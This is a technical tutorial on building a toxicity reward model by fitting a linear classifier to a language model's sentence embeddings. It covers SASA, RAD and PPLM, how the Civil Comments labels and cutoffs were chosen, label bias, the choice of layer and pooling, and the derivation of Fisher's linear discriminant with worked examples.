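# Building a reward model from a language model's sentence embeddings with a linear classifier

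## What is built, and what one needs to know first

A reward model is a program that takes a text and returns a number, which is higher the more the text shows some property its builders want, such as politeness, truthfulness, or the absence of toxic language like insults and threats. Developers use this score to push a language model toward that property. The reward model is usually a second language model trained for the purpose, but another method takes less compute. A language model turns every text it processes into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. If people have labelled enough texts for the property, a simple linear rule fitted to the vectors of those texts can compute the score. Developers then use the score to steer the same model that produced the vectors.

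The most complete published example is self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA). *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it to reduce toxicity in three language models with 762 million to 8 billion parameters, all small by current standards.

### How a language model generates text

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, called the hidden state, at every token position. In the models relevant here, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. The hidden state at the last token therefore draws on the whole text so far, and adding a token does not change the earlier hidden states.

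To choose the next token, the model takes the last layer's hidden state at the last position and computes from it one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Each logit is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the hidden state, with a different set of weights for each token. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

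Temperature and top-p change the token probabilities before the next token is sampled. Temperature is a number that divides all the logits. For example, if there are only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits, and the probabilities become roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With p at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, the first two tokens are kept, with new probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If a temperature of 0.1 is applied before top-p, the first token has over 99.99% of the probability and is the only one kept. A steering method that re-weights only the kept tokens, as SASA does, then can't change which token is sampled.

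### From a text to a score

A sentence embedding is one vector that represents a whole text. The simplest choice is to use the last token's hidden state from the last layer unchanged, as Ko and colleagues do, since it depends on everything before it. Another option is to average the hidden states of all the tokens.

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. For example, if an embedding has two coordinates, (2, 1), the weights are 3 and 4, and the threshold is 5, then the sum is 10, which is 5 above the threshold. The length of the weight vector is also 5, and dividing by it gives a margin of 1, so the embedding lies one unit from the boundary, on the positive side. An embedding at (0, 0) would have a margin of −1. Real embeddings have around a thousand coordinates or more, and the boundary is a flat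 surface in that space, but the arithmetic is the same. The language model computes its logits in the same way, but with one output for each token in its vocabulary instead of a single output.

The margin makes the classifier usable as a reward. If the classifier is good, the margin ranks a vicious continuation as more toxic than a mildly rude one, while a label of toxic or non-toxic would not distinguish them.

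### The five steps

The job has five steps, and we can follow an example from Ko and colleagues through all of them. A speaker tells someone that they hate them and calls them a drama queen, and then the text stops at "I wish you". In one possible ending, the speaker regrets the other person's way of life. In another, the speaker wishes them a horrible death.

1. **Label.** People read many texts and rate each for the attribute. An annotator who saw the version with the death wish would presumably mark it as toxic. For SASA, Ko and colleagues took a public collection of about two million online comments that already carried such ratings, the Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification dataset.

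2. **Embed.** The language model processes each text once, and the program saves the final hidden state. The death wish is now a vector with the label "toxic" attached. Nothing in the model changes.

3. **Fit.** A fitting procedure finds the weights and the threshold that best separate the two groups of vectors. SASA computes them directly from the average and the spread of each group, so there is no training loop. Our sentence is one point in the toxic group and shifts that group's average very slightly.

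4. **Test.** The classifier scores labelled texts that played no part in the fit. If the death wish were among these, it should get a negative margin and the milder ending a positive one. This step is easy to leave out. IBM's *SASA*, a demonstration notebook, fits the classifier to 70 non-toxic and 30 toxic comments and goes straight on to generating text.

5. **Steer.** The model continues from "I wish you". Top-p sampling leaves "die" in play with a probability of 0.03, along with 20 other candidates. SASA appends each candidate to the text in turn, computes the margin of the result, and moves probability toward the candidates with higher margins without straying too far from the original odds. "Die" had the most negative margin of all, and its probability fell to 0.003.

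After this re-weighting, the word still has about one chance in 330 of being chosen. MIT's *Training LLMs to self-detoxify their language* (2025), an article for lay readers, slightly overstates the effect at one point by describing the algorithm as selecting a word that keeps the phrase in the non-toxic region, but it later describes the re-weighting correctly. How far the odds move depends on the steering strength, β. At β = 0 the model behaves exactly as it did before, and the user can change β later without refitting the classifier because the saved vector stays the same.

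### A frozen network and a fine-tuned one

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) took the more usual approach in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on about 1.8 million Jigsaw comments to recognise toxicity. They then used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a training process that changed the weights of a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They gave the reward after each text was complete. This approach requires training both the reward model and the language model.

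A fine-tuned reward model normally ends in a linear layer on top of a hidden state, just like one built on a frozen network. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, so the hidden states move until a linear boundary can separate them. When the network is frozen, training can move only the boundary. If toxic and harmless sentences are mixed together in the embedding space, no linear classifier can separate them. Ko and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they attribute some of SASA's errors to the original model's embedding space.

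One can fine-tune the scorer without retraining the language model. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD; Deng and Raffel, 2023) keeps the separate reward model but uses it only during generation. RAD is the method most similar to SASA and the main baseline in the experiments. Its reward model is GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on the Jigsaw comments to predict a toxicity rating between 0 and 1. At each step, RAD uses this model to score the most likely next tokens, then adjusts their probabilities based on the scores.

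Two features of RAD's design deserve some explanation. The reward model is unidirectional, meaning that information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the program can store its hidden states and process just the new token each time. The saving is large. For 20 candidates at each of 20 steps, re-reading every candidate text from its beginning would mean processing 4,200 tokens (leaving the prompt aside), against 400 with storage. The other feature is the training target. During generation the reward model has to judge unfinished sentences, so Deng and Raffel penalise its errors on every prefix of a training comment, with more weight on the longer ones:

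L = [1·(r₁ − r̂)² + 2·(r₂ − r̂)² + … + l·(r_l − r̂)²] / (1 + 2 + … + l)

Here r_t is the model's prediction after t tokens, r̂ is the human rating of the whole comment, and l is the comment's length in tokens. In a 20-token comment, the prediction from the complete text gets 20/210 of the weight, a little under a tenth, and the prediction from the first token gets 1/210.

SASA has no counterpart to this. Ko and colleagues fit the classifier to the embeddings of complete comments and then apply it to unfinished sentences. The fitting procedure doesn't guarantee that a boundary drawn between finished texts is also right for "I wish you die", so this has to be tested.

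Keeping the network frozen mostly saves training. The fit needs one pass over the labelled texts and some matrix arithmetic, and it produces a single vector and a threshold, whereas RAD needs a second network of 124 million parameters. Switching from toxicity to another attribute means fitting another vector. The method also suits someone who can run a model but doesn't have permission to change its weights.

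The savings at run time are less clear. On Llama-2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, Ko and colleagues measured 3.1 hours of decoding for SASA against 5.6 for RAD, but SASA used slightly more memory, 17.3 GB against 16.7, and they had optimised neither. The comparison may also differ for larger models, because RAD scores text with a small network. Deng and Raffel put RAD's computation at 3.4 times that of ordinary decoding on GPT-2 Large but only 1.03 times on the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. SASA, by contrast, has to get the embedding of each candidate text from the main model, however large that is.

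This method is also less portable than a reward model that takes text as input, such as RAD's, which Deng and Raffel used with both GPT-2 Large and the LLaMA models. A vector fitted to Llama-2's hidden states can't be used with another model, so every new model needs a new pass over the labelled data. The method won't work if a provider sells access to a model's text but keeps its hidden states private.

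### Where the method comes from

Guiding generation with a small classifier on a model's own hidden states predates SASA. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020, used a single learned layer on a 345-million-parameter GPT-2, with about a thousand parameters for each attribute. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020), which applied the technique to dialogue, describes training a linear classifier on the average of a sentence's hidden states over its tokens. The method, known as PPLM, has essentially the same kind of scorer as SASA, but uses the score to alter the hidden states by gradient steps at each token, which is slow.

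RAD followed in 2023 with the opposite combination, a heavier scorer and a lighter way of steering. SASA can be described as PPLM's scorer joined to RAD's steering. Ko and colleagues say that RAD already used the same re-weighting formula, and they add a proof that it is the optimal solution to a stated problem. The SASA paper first appeared in October 2024 as *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, and ICLR published it in 2025 with "Can Become" in place of "can be".

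In October 2025 IBM Research announced AI Steerability 360, an open-source library of steering methods. The launch post, *Lightweight tools for ‘steering’ LLMs down the right path*, lists SASA and RAD among the library's first four methods for controlling decoding. The accompanying paper, *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, July 2026), sorts steering methods by where they intervene: the prompt, the weights, the internal states or the decoding process. In this scheme, PPLM acts on the internal states and SASA on decoding, though their classifiers are similar.

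### Whether SASA needs a reward model

Ko and colleagues say repeatedly that SASA works without an external reward model, and their table of detoxification methods has a "No" for SASA in the column for external models. A similar table in Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, has a tick for SASA as requiring a "learned auxiliary module". Both entries are correct because the columns cover different things. Saglam and Kalogerias count probes, classifiers and learned subspaces as auxiliary modules, and SASA has a learned classifier. Ko and colleagues' column is about whether a method uses a second model, and SASA doesn't.

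The tables need careful reading because each shows its authors' own method as needing nothing. Saglam and Kalogerias give PPLM no tick for a learned module, although its classifier is learned, as SASA's is. The reason may be that PPLM also has a version that uses only a word list. Their own method queries a toxicity scorer, such as Google's Perspective API, while it searches for a better output, but they treat the scorer as given and do not count it as a module.

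The name "self-detoxification" slightly overstates the model's role. The model produces the vectors, but the classifier learns which of them are toxic from human ratings of the comments, so the quality of those ratings limits how accurate it can be.

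## Choosing and labelling the sentences

The choice of labels determines what the reward measures. For the data behind SASA, people judged toxicity on behalf of Jigsaw, a Google team that works on online abuse. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. This definition doesn't cover polite lies or courteous instructions for breaking into a house, so a reward fitted to these labels won't discourage them.

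### The Civil Comments data

The two million texts are reader comments from Civil Comments, a plugin that roughly 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. When the platform closed, it released the comments as a public archive, and Jigsaw added the toxicity labels. Raters marked each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". According to TensorFlow's data page, the published label is the fraction of raters who judged the comment toxic. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) gives two examples. "Who would read a book by a woman." has a label of 0.83, which would result if five of six raters judged it toxic. A comment asking why someone had assumed that the nurses in a story were women has a label of 0.

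Published accounts differ on how many people rated each comment. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) gives ten, with more than 100 for some comments, while *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) gives an average of three to ten. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) gives at least ten, which can't be right for every comment, because the first training example in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* has four raters. The data files include the count for each comment, which is worth using because a label of 0.25 from four raters means that only one of them applied it.

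Hugging Face's entry on who the raters were is blank. The raters judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to. They could not have known whether "Good riddance" appeared under an article about a closed motorway, where it is harmless, or under an obituary, where it is vicious.

### Where to cut

A linear classifier like SASA's needs two groups, so Ko and colleagues convert the fractions into binary labels. They call a comment non-toxic only if its original label is exactly 0, so one annotator calling it toxic is enough to put it in the toxic group. This gives them 1,401,758 non-toxic and 597,754 toxic comments.

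The usual cutoff is 0.5. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023) justifies it by saying that most raters would then have called the comment toxic. With this cutoff, Duchêne and colleagues count 159,782 toxic comments, or 8.0% of the total, and Borkan and colleagues also report 8.0% for the training portion. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* reports only 5.9%. Comments whose raters split evenly may explain the gap, so it helps to record whether a score of exactly 0.5 counts as toxic.

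At least one rater, but not a majority, objected to about 438,000 comments, which make up 73% of SASA's toxic group. IBM's demonstration notebook seems to use the same threshold, because it counts 29,049 of 97,320 comments as toxic, the same 30% share as in SASA. If so, a majority of raters probably objected to only about eight of the 30 toxic comments used to train its classifier.

The choice of cut changes what the classifier measures. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, one for heated argument and one for slurs and threats. Let the comments with no objections average (0, 0), those with a few objections (1, 0), and those that most raters called toxic (2, 3). SASA's cut at 0 puts the last two groups together as toxic, with an average of about (1.27, 0.80). If the spread is the same in every direction, the classifier's weights are proportional to the difference between the toxic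 and non-toxic averages, so heated argument gets about 1.6 times as much weight as slurs and threats. A cut at 0.5 moves the comments with a few objections to the non-toxic group. The difference becomes (1.76, 3), and slurs and threats get 1.7 times as much weight as heated argument. I made up the coordinates but used the real group sizes. The effect is general, and a classifier fitted with the cut at 0 mostly learns to recognise comments that at least one person objected to.

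The cut at 0 is also sensitive to careless raters. If each rater independently flagged 3% of harmless comments by mistake, this cut would put 26% of the harmless comments with ten raters in the toxic group, and 11% of those with four. With ten raters, the cut at 0.5 would mislabel about five harmless comments in a million. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) describes the same problem in another collection with five ratings per comment, where using the highest rating as the label often meant following a single outlier.

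SASA's choice still has an advantage, because every rater accepted every comment in its non-toxic group, and a developer may want the model to stay close to language that nobody minds. One compromise is to keep that group, use only comments at 0.5 or above as the toxic group, and discard the 22% in between. Another is to require a minimum number of votes. For a set of Wikipedia comments with about ten raters each, *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) counts a comment as toxic only if it has at least three toxic votes and more toxic votes than healthy ones. Ko and colleagues don't compare different cutoffs, so anyone building a reward this way should fit the classifier with two or three of them and test each. This requires data that keep the fractions. According to TensorFlow, the labels in Jigsaw's earlier Wikipedia collection are only 0 or 1, set by majority.

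### Single texts, replies and comparisons

Ko and colleagues define their method for pairs of a prompt and a response, but the Jigsaw comments have no prompts, so they trained SASA's classifier on standalone texts. This is adequate for insults, which are usually recognisable without context, but it works poorly for a chatbot answer such as "Yes, you should", whose meaning depends on the question. TensorFlow offers 9,969 Civil Comments that raters relabelled with the previous comment visible. These are enough to check how often context changes the label, but probably too few to train a classifier on their own.

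People can also compare texts instead of rating them. For a later competition, Jigsaw showed annotators two comments and asked which was more toxic. Comparisons remove the need to choose a cutoff, and two people with different standards of politeness may still agree on which comment is worse. But comparisons don't establish whether either text is acceptable, since one is ranked above the other even when both are vile. Ko and colleagues give a version of their classifier for such data, which works on the difference between the two embeddings. It suits datasets like Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which people marked the better of two answers from an AI assistant.

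### How many examples, and in what proportion

Ko and colleagues found that their classifier's accuracy levelled off at around 500,000 comments, although they used all two million. The 100 comments in IBM's notebook are enough to show that the code runs. But fitting the classifier requires estimating how all 768 coordinates of the notebook's embeddings vary together, which isn't possible with fewer comments than coordinates.

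Unequal group sizes matter less here than in most classification, because a group's average does not grow with its size. The main danger is that the smaller group has too few examples to give a reliable average. Other fitting methods are more sensitive to imbalance, and people often balance the groups by discarding harmless texts. This can remove most of the data. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, for example, started with 100,000 comments and had 11,000 left after balancing.

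Giving the positive examples extra weight is of doubtful benefit to a reward. Duchêne and colleagues kept every comment with at least one of six toxicity labels and a random tenth of the rest, then fine-tuned several networks on the result. On test data with the natural proportions, one of them, RoBERTa, found 89% of the positive labels, but only 38% of its positive predictions were correct. With the extra weight, it found 92% of the positive labels, but only 33% of its positive predictions were correct. The probability that a toxic text scored higher than a harmless one stayed at 0.981. The extra weight had moved the threshold without improving the ranking, which is what a reward mainly depends on.

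### Labels from a model

A language model can label texts far faster than people can. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) shows how to keep the labels comparable. It gives two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the same four options and definitions that the human raters had, and runs its most expensive labellers on a sample of 60,668 comments from Civil Comments. It also compares one randomly chosen human rater with the majority of the others, which is a sensible baseline for judging a model because individual people don't always match the majority either.

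Labelling text with an existing toxicity classifier is even cheaper. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models continue 2,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and scored each continuation with a ready-made classifier. They then removed one token at a time and labelled a token as toxic if removing it lowered the score enough. The examples come from the model that the developer wants to steer, which is an advantage over news comments from 2017. But the labels still depend on those comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* lists three popular toxicity classifiers trained at least partly on Civil Comments, and any errors they learned from it will carry over to the new labels.

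### Attributes other than toxicity

For other attributes, the difficulty is finding labels. The Civil Comments data include several narrower labels than general toxicity. At the 0.5 cut, Duchêne and colleagues count 118,079 insults, 14,761 identity attacks, 10,671 obscene comments, 5,127 sexually explicit comments and 4,725 threats. Someone who cares mainly about threats could fit a classifier to those 4,725, but the severe toxicity label, with 13 comments, is useless at this cut. There are about three insults for every four toxic comments, so a reward fitted to the general toxicity label would largely reward not insulting people.

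The developer needs other data for truthfulness or helpfulness, and the same questions apply: who judged the texts, what they could see, and how the publisher combined their answers. Truthfulness is harder to label than toxicity in one respect, because a rater can't recognise a false statement just by reading it.

### How bias enters with the labels

People who attack a group usually name it. Comments that mention a frequently attacked group are therefore more often toxic than average, as Borkan and colleagues found when raters marked which identities appeared in 450,000 of the comments:

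| Identity mentioned | Comments | Labelled toxic |
|---|---:|---:|
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.00% |
| Female | 53,429 | 13.68% |
| Male | 44,484 | 15.03% |
| Transgender | 2,499 | 21.29% |
| Heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.77% |
| Homosexual | 10,997 | 28.38% |

Nearly three-quarters of the comments that mention homosexuality are harmless. But words such as "gay" are more common in the toxic group, so they shift that group's average, and the classifier can give them a negative weight even if the raters made no mistakes. In an example from Jigsaw slides published by Data Council, an early model trained on Wikipedia comments gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82 out of 1.

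Raters' judgments can add a second bias. If raters mistake an unfamiliar dialect for rudeness, the classifier will learn to penalise the dialect, and a steered model will avoid it. This is hard to check with the Civil Comments files because their identity fields record whom a comment mentions but not how its author writes. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) provides labels for 25,500 comments from three groups of raters, one African American, one LGBTQ and one from the general US population, with five ratings per comment from each group. A developer can fit a separate classifier to each group's labels and see where the scores differ.

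### What the remedies achieve

The best-documented remedy is to add harmless examples that contain the affected words. Jigsaw added 4,620 non-toxic examples from Wikipedia articles to the 127,820 comments used to train its early model. Borkan and colleagues then compared the first version of Jigsaw's Perspective toxicity classifier with a later one that used this technique. They measured the probability that a toxic sentence without a given identity word would get a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence with it. On simple template sentences, this probability rose from 0.43, which is worse than chance, to 0.91 for "homosexual", and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

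Scores on real comments improved less. They rose for most identities in comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the new examples, but changed much less over comments of all lengths. Scores did not improve for comments mentioning Black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no examples. Adding examples seems to help mainly with the groups and comment lengths those examples cover.

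Adding harmless comments can also take a lot of text. Bringing the toxic share of comments mentioning homosexuality down from 28% to the overall 8% would take about 28,000 more harmless ones, which is more than twice the total number of comments mentioning homosexuality in the data. Counting each existing harmless one about 4.6 times when computing the averages needs no new text, but it relies heavily on fewer than 8,000 comments. Giving all toxic comments more weight is not a substitute. When Duchêne and colleagues did so with RoBERTa, a similar measure averaged over identities rose only from 0.890 to 0.898.

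Adding raters reduces random error but not bias that the raters share. Suppose 40% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic. Its chance of reaching the 0.5 cutoff is 52% with four raters, 37% with ten and about 3% with a hundred. But if the whole pool misreads a dialect, a hundred raters will misread it more consistently than four, so the developer needs different raters.

### Read a sample before going on

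It is worth checking the labels before computing any embeddings. To do this, you can draw 100 random comments from each side of the cut, shuffle them, judge each one against the written definition with its label hidden, and count how often you disagree with the label. If 20 of the 100 toxic labels look wrong, the true error rate in that group is probably between 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to decide whether to move the cut. A second reader helps separate mislabelled comments from ambiguous ones, which are those the two readers disagree on.

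With SASA's cut, about 73 of the 100 comments from the toxic side will have labels below 0.5, so it helps to count the errors in those separately. If most of those comments look harmless, you can raise the cut or drop that band. Reading 50 toxic-labelled comments that mention a frequently attacked group can also help show whether the raters objected to an attack or only to the subject.

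## Embedding the sentences and fitting the classifier

Once the labels look sound, the language model processes each text and the program keeps one vector per text. Llama-2-7b has 32 layers, so a 50-token comment produces 1,600 hidden states, each with 4,096 coordinates. The developer has to choose which layer and token positions to use before fitting the classifier.

### The last token or an average

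Ko and colleagues use the hidden state at the last token. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, instead average the hidden states of all the tokens to detect harmful content. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) averages over up to 64 tokens of the model's reply and leaves out the prompt.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) includes two more options. One scores every token, averages the scores within each 16-token window and keeps the highest average. The other learns how much weight to give each token. Windows are useful for long answers because a short harmful passage has little effect on an average over the whole answer. For example, a 16-token threat makes up 8% of a 200-token answer, but it can fill one window.

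There is little direct evidence on which option is best. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the last token separated the labels better than the maximum over tokens, for both truthfulness and sentiment, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. This result doesn't show how an average over tokens would have done.

For steering one token at a time, there is a mechanical reason to prefer the last token. Adding a token leaves the earlier hidden states unchanged, so if the first t − 1 tokens have the average m and the candidate's hidden state is h, the new average is

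((t − 1)·m + h) / t

Only h differs between candidates, and the formula divides it by t. Suppose the hidden states of two candidates lie 4 units apart in the direction that the classifier measures. If the embedding is the last token's hidden state, their margins differ by 4 at any text length. With an average, they differ by 0.4 in a 10-token text and by 0.04 in a 100-token text, so the steering would weaken as the text grew. The weakening doesn't matter when the reward only has to score complete answers, so an average is a reasonable choice there.

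The last token's hidden state depends heavily on which token it is. Many comments end with a full stop, while a candidate token during generation may be half a word. To address this, the developer could train the linear classifier on every prefix, as RAD does. One pass through the model already produces the hidden state at every position, so the developer could add them all to the training data with the label of the whole comment. A likely drawback is that most prefixes of a toxic comment are harmless, so labelling them toxic would bring the two groups' embeddings closer together.

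Another approach is to end every text the same way. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds a 29-token reminder after each prompt and uses the hidden state at the reminder's last token to detect malicious requests. The extra computation is acceptable when the classifier runs once per request. In SASA, each candidate would require processing 30 tokens instead of one, so a step with 20 candidates would require processing 600 tokens instead of 20.

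### The last layer or an earlier one

The model computes its logits directly from the last layer's hidden state, so that vector has to be useful for predicting the next token, which isn't the same as describing the text so far. Jiao and colleagues argue that detectors that use only the last layer miss information about harm that earlier layers contain. Their detector, SIREN, combines all the layers. On seven safety benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an average F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) of 86.3%, against 77.0% for a version of the same model that Meta fine-tuned as a safety filter. We can't attribute the whole gap to the use of more layers, because SIREN also has a non-linear network on top and was trained on data from the same benchmarks.

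Studies that compare layers with a linear classifier find small differences between them. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a random text from one group scores higher than a random text from the other, where 0.5 is chance. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, predicted from the prompt alone whether a 4-billion-parameter model's code would pass its tests. Among the top eight of the model's 36 layers, the cross-validated AUROC was highest at layer 30 (0.878) and only slightly lower at the last layer (0.873). Sadeghi and Becker tried ten depths in each of their models, and a layer 44% of the way up came within 0.004 of the best one on average.

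Neither result settles which layer to use for toxicity. Di Cicco tested no middle layers, and Sadeghi and Becker's figure shows that a middle layer does well but not how much worse the last one is. The closest evidence comes from *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), which lets a classifier learn how much weight to give each of a model's 28 layers. For toxic prompts that it classified correctly, the weight was spread over layers 17 to 28, while for harmless ones it was mostly on the last two. This suggests that signs of toxicity appear well before the last layer, although a layer's weight doesn't measure its accuracy.

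A sensible procedure is to try the last layer, one about two-thirds of the way up and one near the middle, all of which the model computes in the same pass. The final test should use different texts from those used to choose the layer, because the best of several scores overstates how well the classifier works on new texts. Di Cicco avoided this problem by choosing the layer separately for each of 50 random splits, using only the training part. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, as one would expect when the layers perform almost equally well.

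Using an earlier layer would also reduce the computation needed for steering. If the program scored candidates at the fifteenth of 32 layers, it could run the remaining 17 only for the token it picks. With 20 candidates, each step would take 317 layer computations instead of 640.

### Why the set-up must stay the same

The classifier's weights apply to the coordinates of vectors from one layer of one model, and a coordinate in one layer has no fixed relation to the same coordinate in another. Every layer of Llama-2-7b has 4,096 coordinates, so a classifier applied to the wrong layer still returns numbers and the program reports no error. The same can happen if someone fits the classifier to a base model and then uses it to steer a fine-tuned version.

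According to IBM's *API reference*, which includes the source code of its SASA implementation, the model generating the text must match the one used for the fit, but the code doesn't check this. It saves the weights and the midpoint between the groups without recording which model they came from. It also always uses the same file name, so a second fit in the same folder overwrites the first. It is worth saving the model's exact version, the layer, the pooling method and the prompt template with the weights.

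A chat model normally receives its input inside a template, which marks each speaker's turn and often includes standing instructions. A hidden state depends on everything before it, so if the developer embeds bare comments and then steers inside the template, all the embeddings may shift. A uniform shift changes all the margins equally, which keeps the candidates in order but makes the threshold wrong. If the shift varies from text to text, the order can change too. The simplest remedy is to embed the labelled texts inside the template, where the model's answer will be.

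Padding can cause a similar error. Programs usually process several texts at once and pad the shorter ones with dummy tokens. IBM's code finds the last real token by counting the real tokens, which works only if the padding comes at the end. If the tokenizer puts the padding at the start, the code picks a position too early in every text except the longest in the batch.

A classifier can be transferred to a different model without embedding the labelled texts again. Sadeghi and Becker ran two models, A and B, on the same neutral text and fitted a matrix M that approximately converts B's hidden states into A's. If w contains the weights of a classifier for A, then Mᵀw contains weights for B, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The transferred classifiers kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance. For example, if B's own classifier had an AUROC of 0.90, the transferred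 one would have an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.86. Transfer is useful when the labelled data are no longer available, but if they are available, fitting a new classifier is better.

### Collecting sums instead of vectors

SASA's classifier needs only the average embedding of each group and a covariance matrix, Σ. The matrix has a row and a column for each embedding coordinate. Its diagonal contains the variance of each coordinate within the groups, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together.

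IBM's code keeps every embedding in memory until the end. For the two million Jigsaw comments and Llama-2-7b, this would take about 33 GB in single precision. Storing them isn't necessary, because the program can add each embedding g to a few running totals and then discard it. It needs the number of texts in each group (N₁ non-toxic and N₂ toxic), the sum of the embeddings in each group, and S, the sum of ggᵀ over all the texts. The outer product ggᵀ is the table of every coordinate multiplied by every other. Dividing the sums by N₁ and N₂ gives the averages μ₁ and μ₂, and the covariance is

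Σ = (S − N₁μ₁μ₁ᵀ − N₂μ₂μ₂ᵀ) / (N₁ + N₂ − 2)

An example with a single coordinate confirms this. Suppose the non-toxic texts have the values 1 and 3, and the toxic ones 5 and 7. Then S is 1 + 9 + 25 + 49 = 84, the averages are 2 and 6, and the formula gives (84 − 8 − 72)/2 = 2. The direct calculation gives the same result, since each value is 1 away from its group's average, so the four squared distances add up to 4, and 4/2 = 2.

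For Llama-2-7b, S takes 134 MB in double precision, however many texts there are. Double precision is important because single precision keeps only about seven digits, and if a coordinate averages 100 and has a variance of 0.01, the formula subtracts 10,000 from 10,000.01. Subtracting a rough average from every embedding first also solves the problem.

The sums also let a developer try different label cutoffs without running the language model again. The developer can keep separate totals for comments that no rater called toxic, other comments below 0.5, and comments at 0.5 or above, which takes about 400 MB. Adding these totals in different combinations gives the classifier for each cutoff, including the version that leaves out the middle band.

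### Deriving the classifier

Ko and colleagues assume that the embeddings in each group follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. The groups have different averages but the same covariance. The density of a group with average μ at the point g is then proportional to

exp(−½ (g − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g − μ))

Here Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ, and multiplying by it gives less weight to differences in directions where the texts vary a lot anyway. To decide which group g more probably came from, one takes the logarithm of each density and subtracts. Both logarithms contain the term −½gᵀΣ⁻¹g, so it cancels. What remains is linear in g:

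log [p(g | non-toxic) / p(g | toxic)] = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2)

SASA's weights and midpoint come straight from this expression:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2  and  b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

The log ratio equals 2wᵀ(g − b), so the text is more probably non-toxic when wᵀ(g − b) is positive. Dividing by the length of w turns this into the margin:

margin = wᵀ(g − b) / ‖w‖

The midpoint b is a vector, and the threshold in the earlier description of a linear classifier is the number wᵀb. The ½ in w doesn't change the sign or the margin. Statisticians call this classifier Fisher's linear discriminant, or linear discriminant analysis. If the assumptions hold, no other score separates the two groups with a higher AUROC.

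A margin is a distance in the model's embedding space, and the scale of that space differs greatly between models. In the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, the average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, Google's open model. The typical spread of a coordinate was therefore about 0.1 in Llama and 63 to 84 in Gemma, so a margin of 1 would be large in Llama but negligible in Gemma.

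### A worked example

Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates, the non-toxic texts average μ₁ = (2, 1), the toxic texts average μ₂ = (0, −1), and the covariance matrix is

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

Its inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. Half the difference between the averages is (1, 1). Multiplying the two gives w = (1 − 1, −1 + 2) = (0, 1), and the midpoint is b = (1, 0). The length of w is 1, so a text's margin is its second coordinate.

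The classifier gives no weight to the first coordinate, even though the groups differ by 2 on both, because the coordinates vary together. Within each group, a text that is one unit higher on the second coordinate is on average one unit higher on the first. The difference of 2 on the second coordinate therefore accounts for the whole difference on the first, so once the second is known, the first adds no information about which group a text belongs to.

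A text at (3, −0.5) has a margin of −0.5, so the classifier labels it toxic. A simpler method, the difference of means, leaves out Σ and uses μ₁ − μ₂ as the weights. Relative to the midpoint, the text is at (2, −0.5). These coordinates add up to 1.5, and dividing by √2 gives a margin of about 1.06, so the difference of means labels the same text clearly non-toxic.

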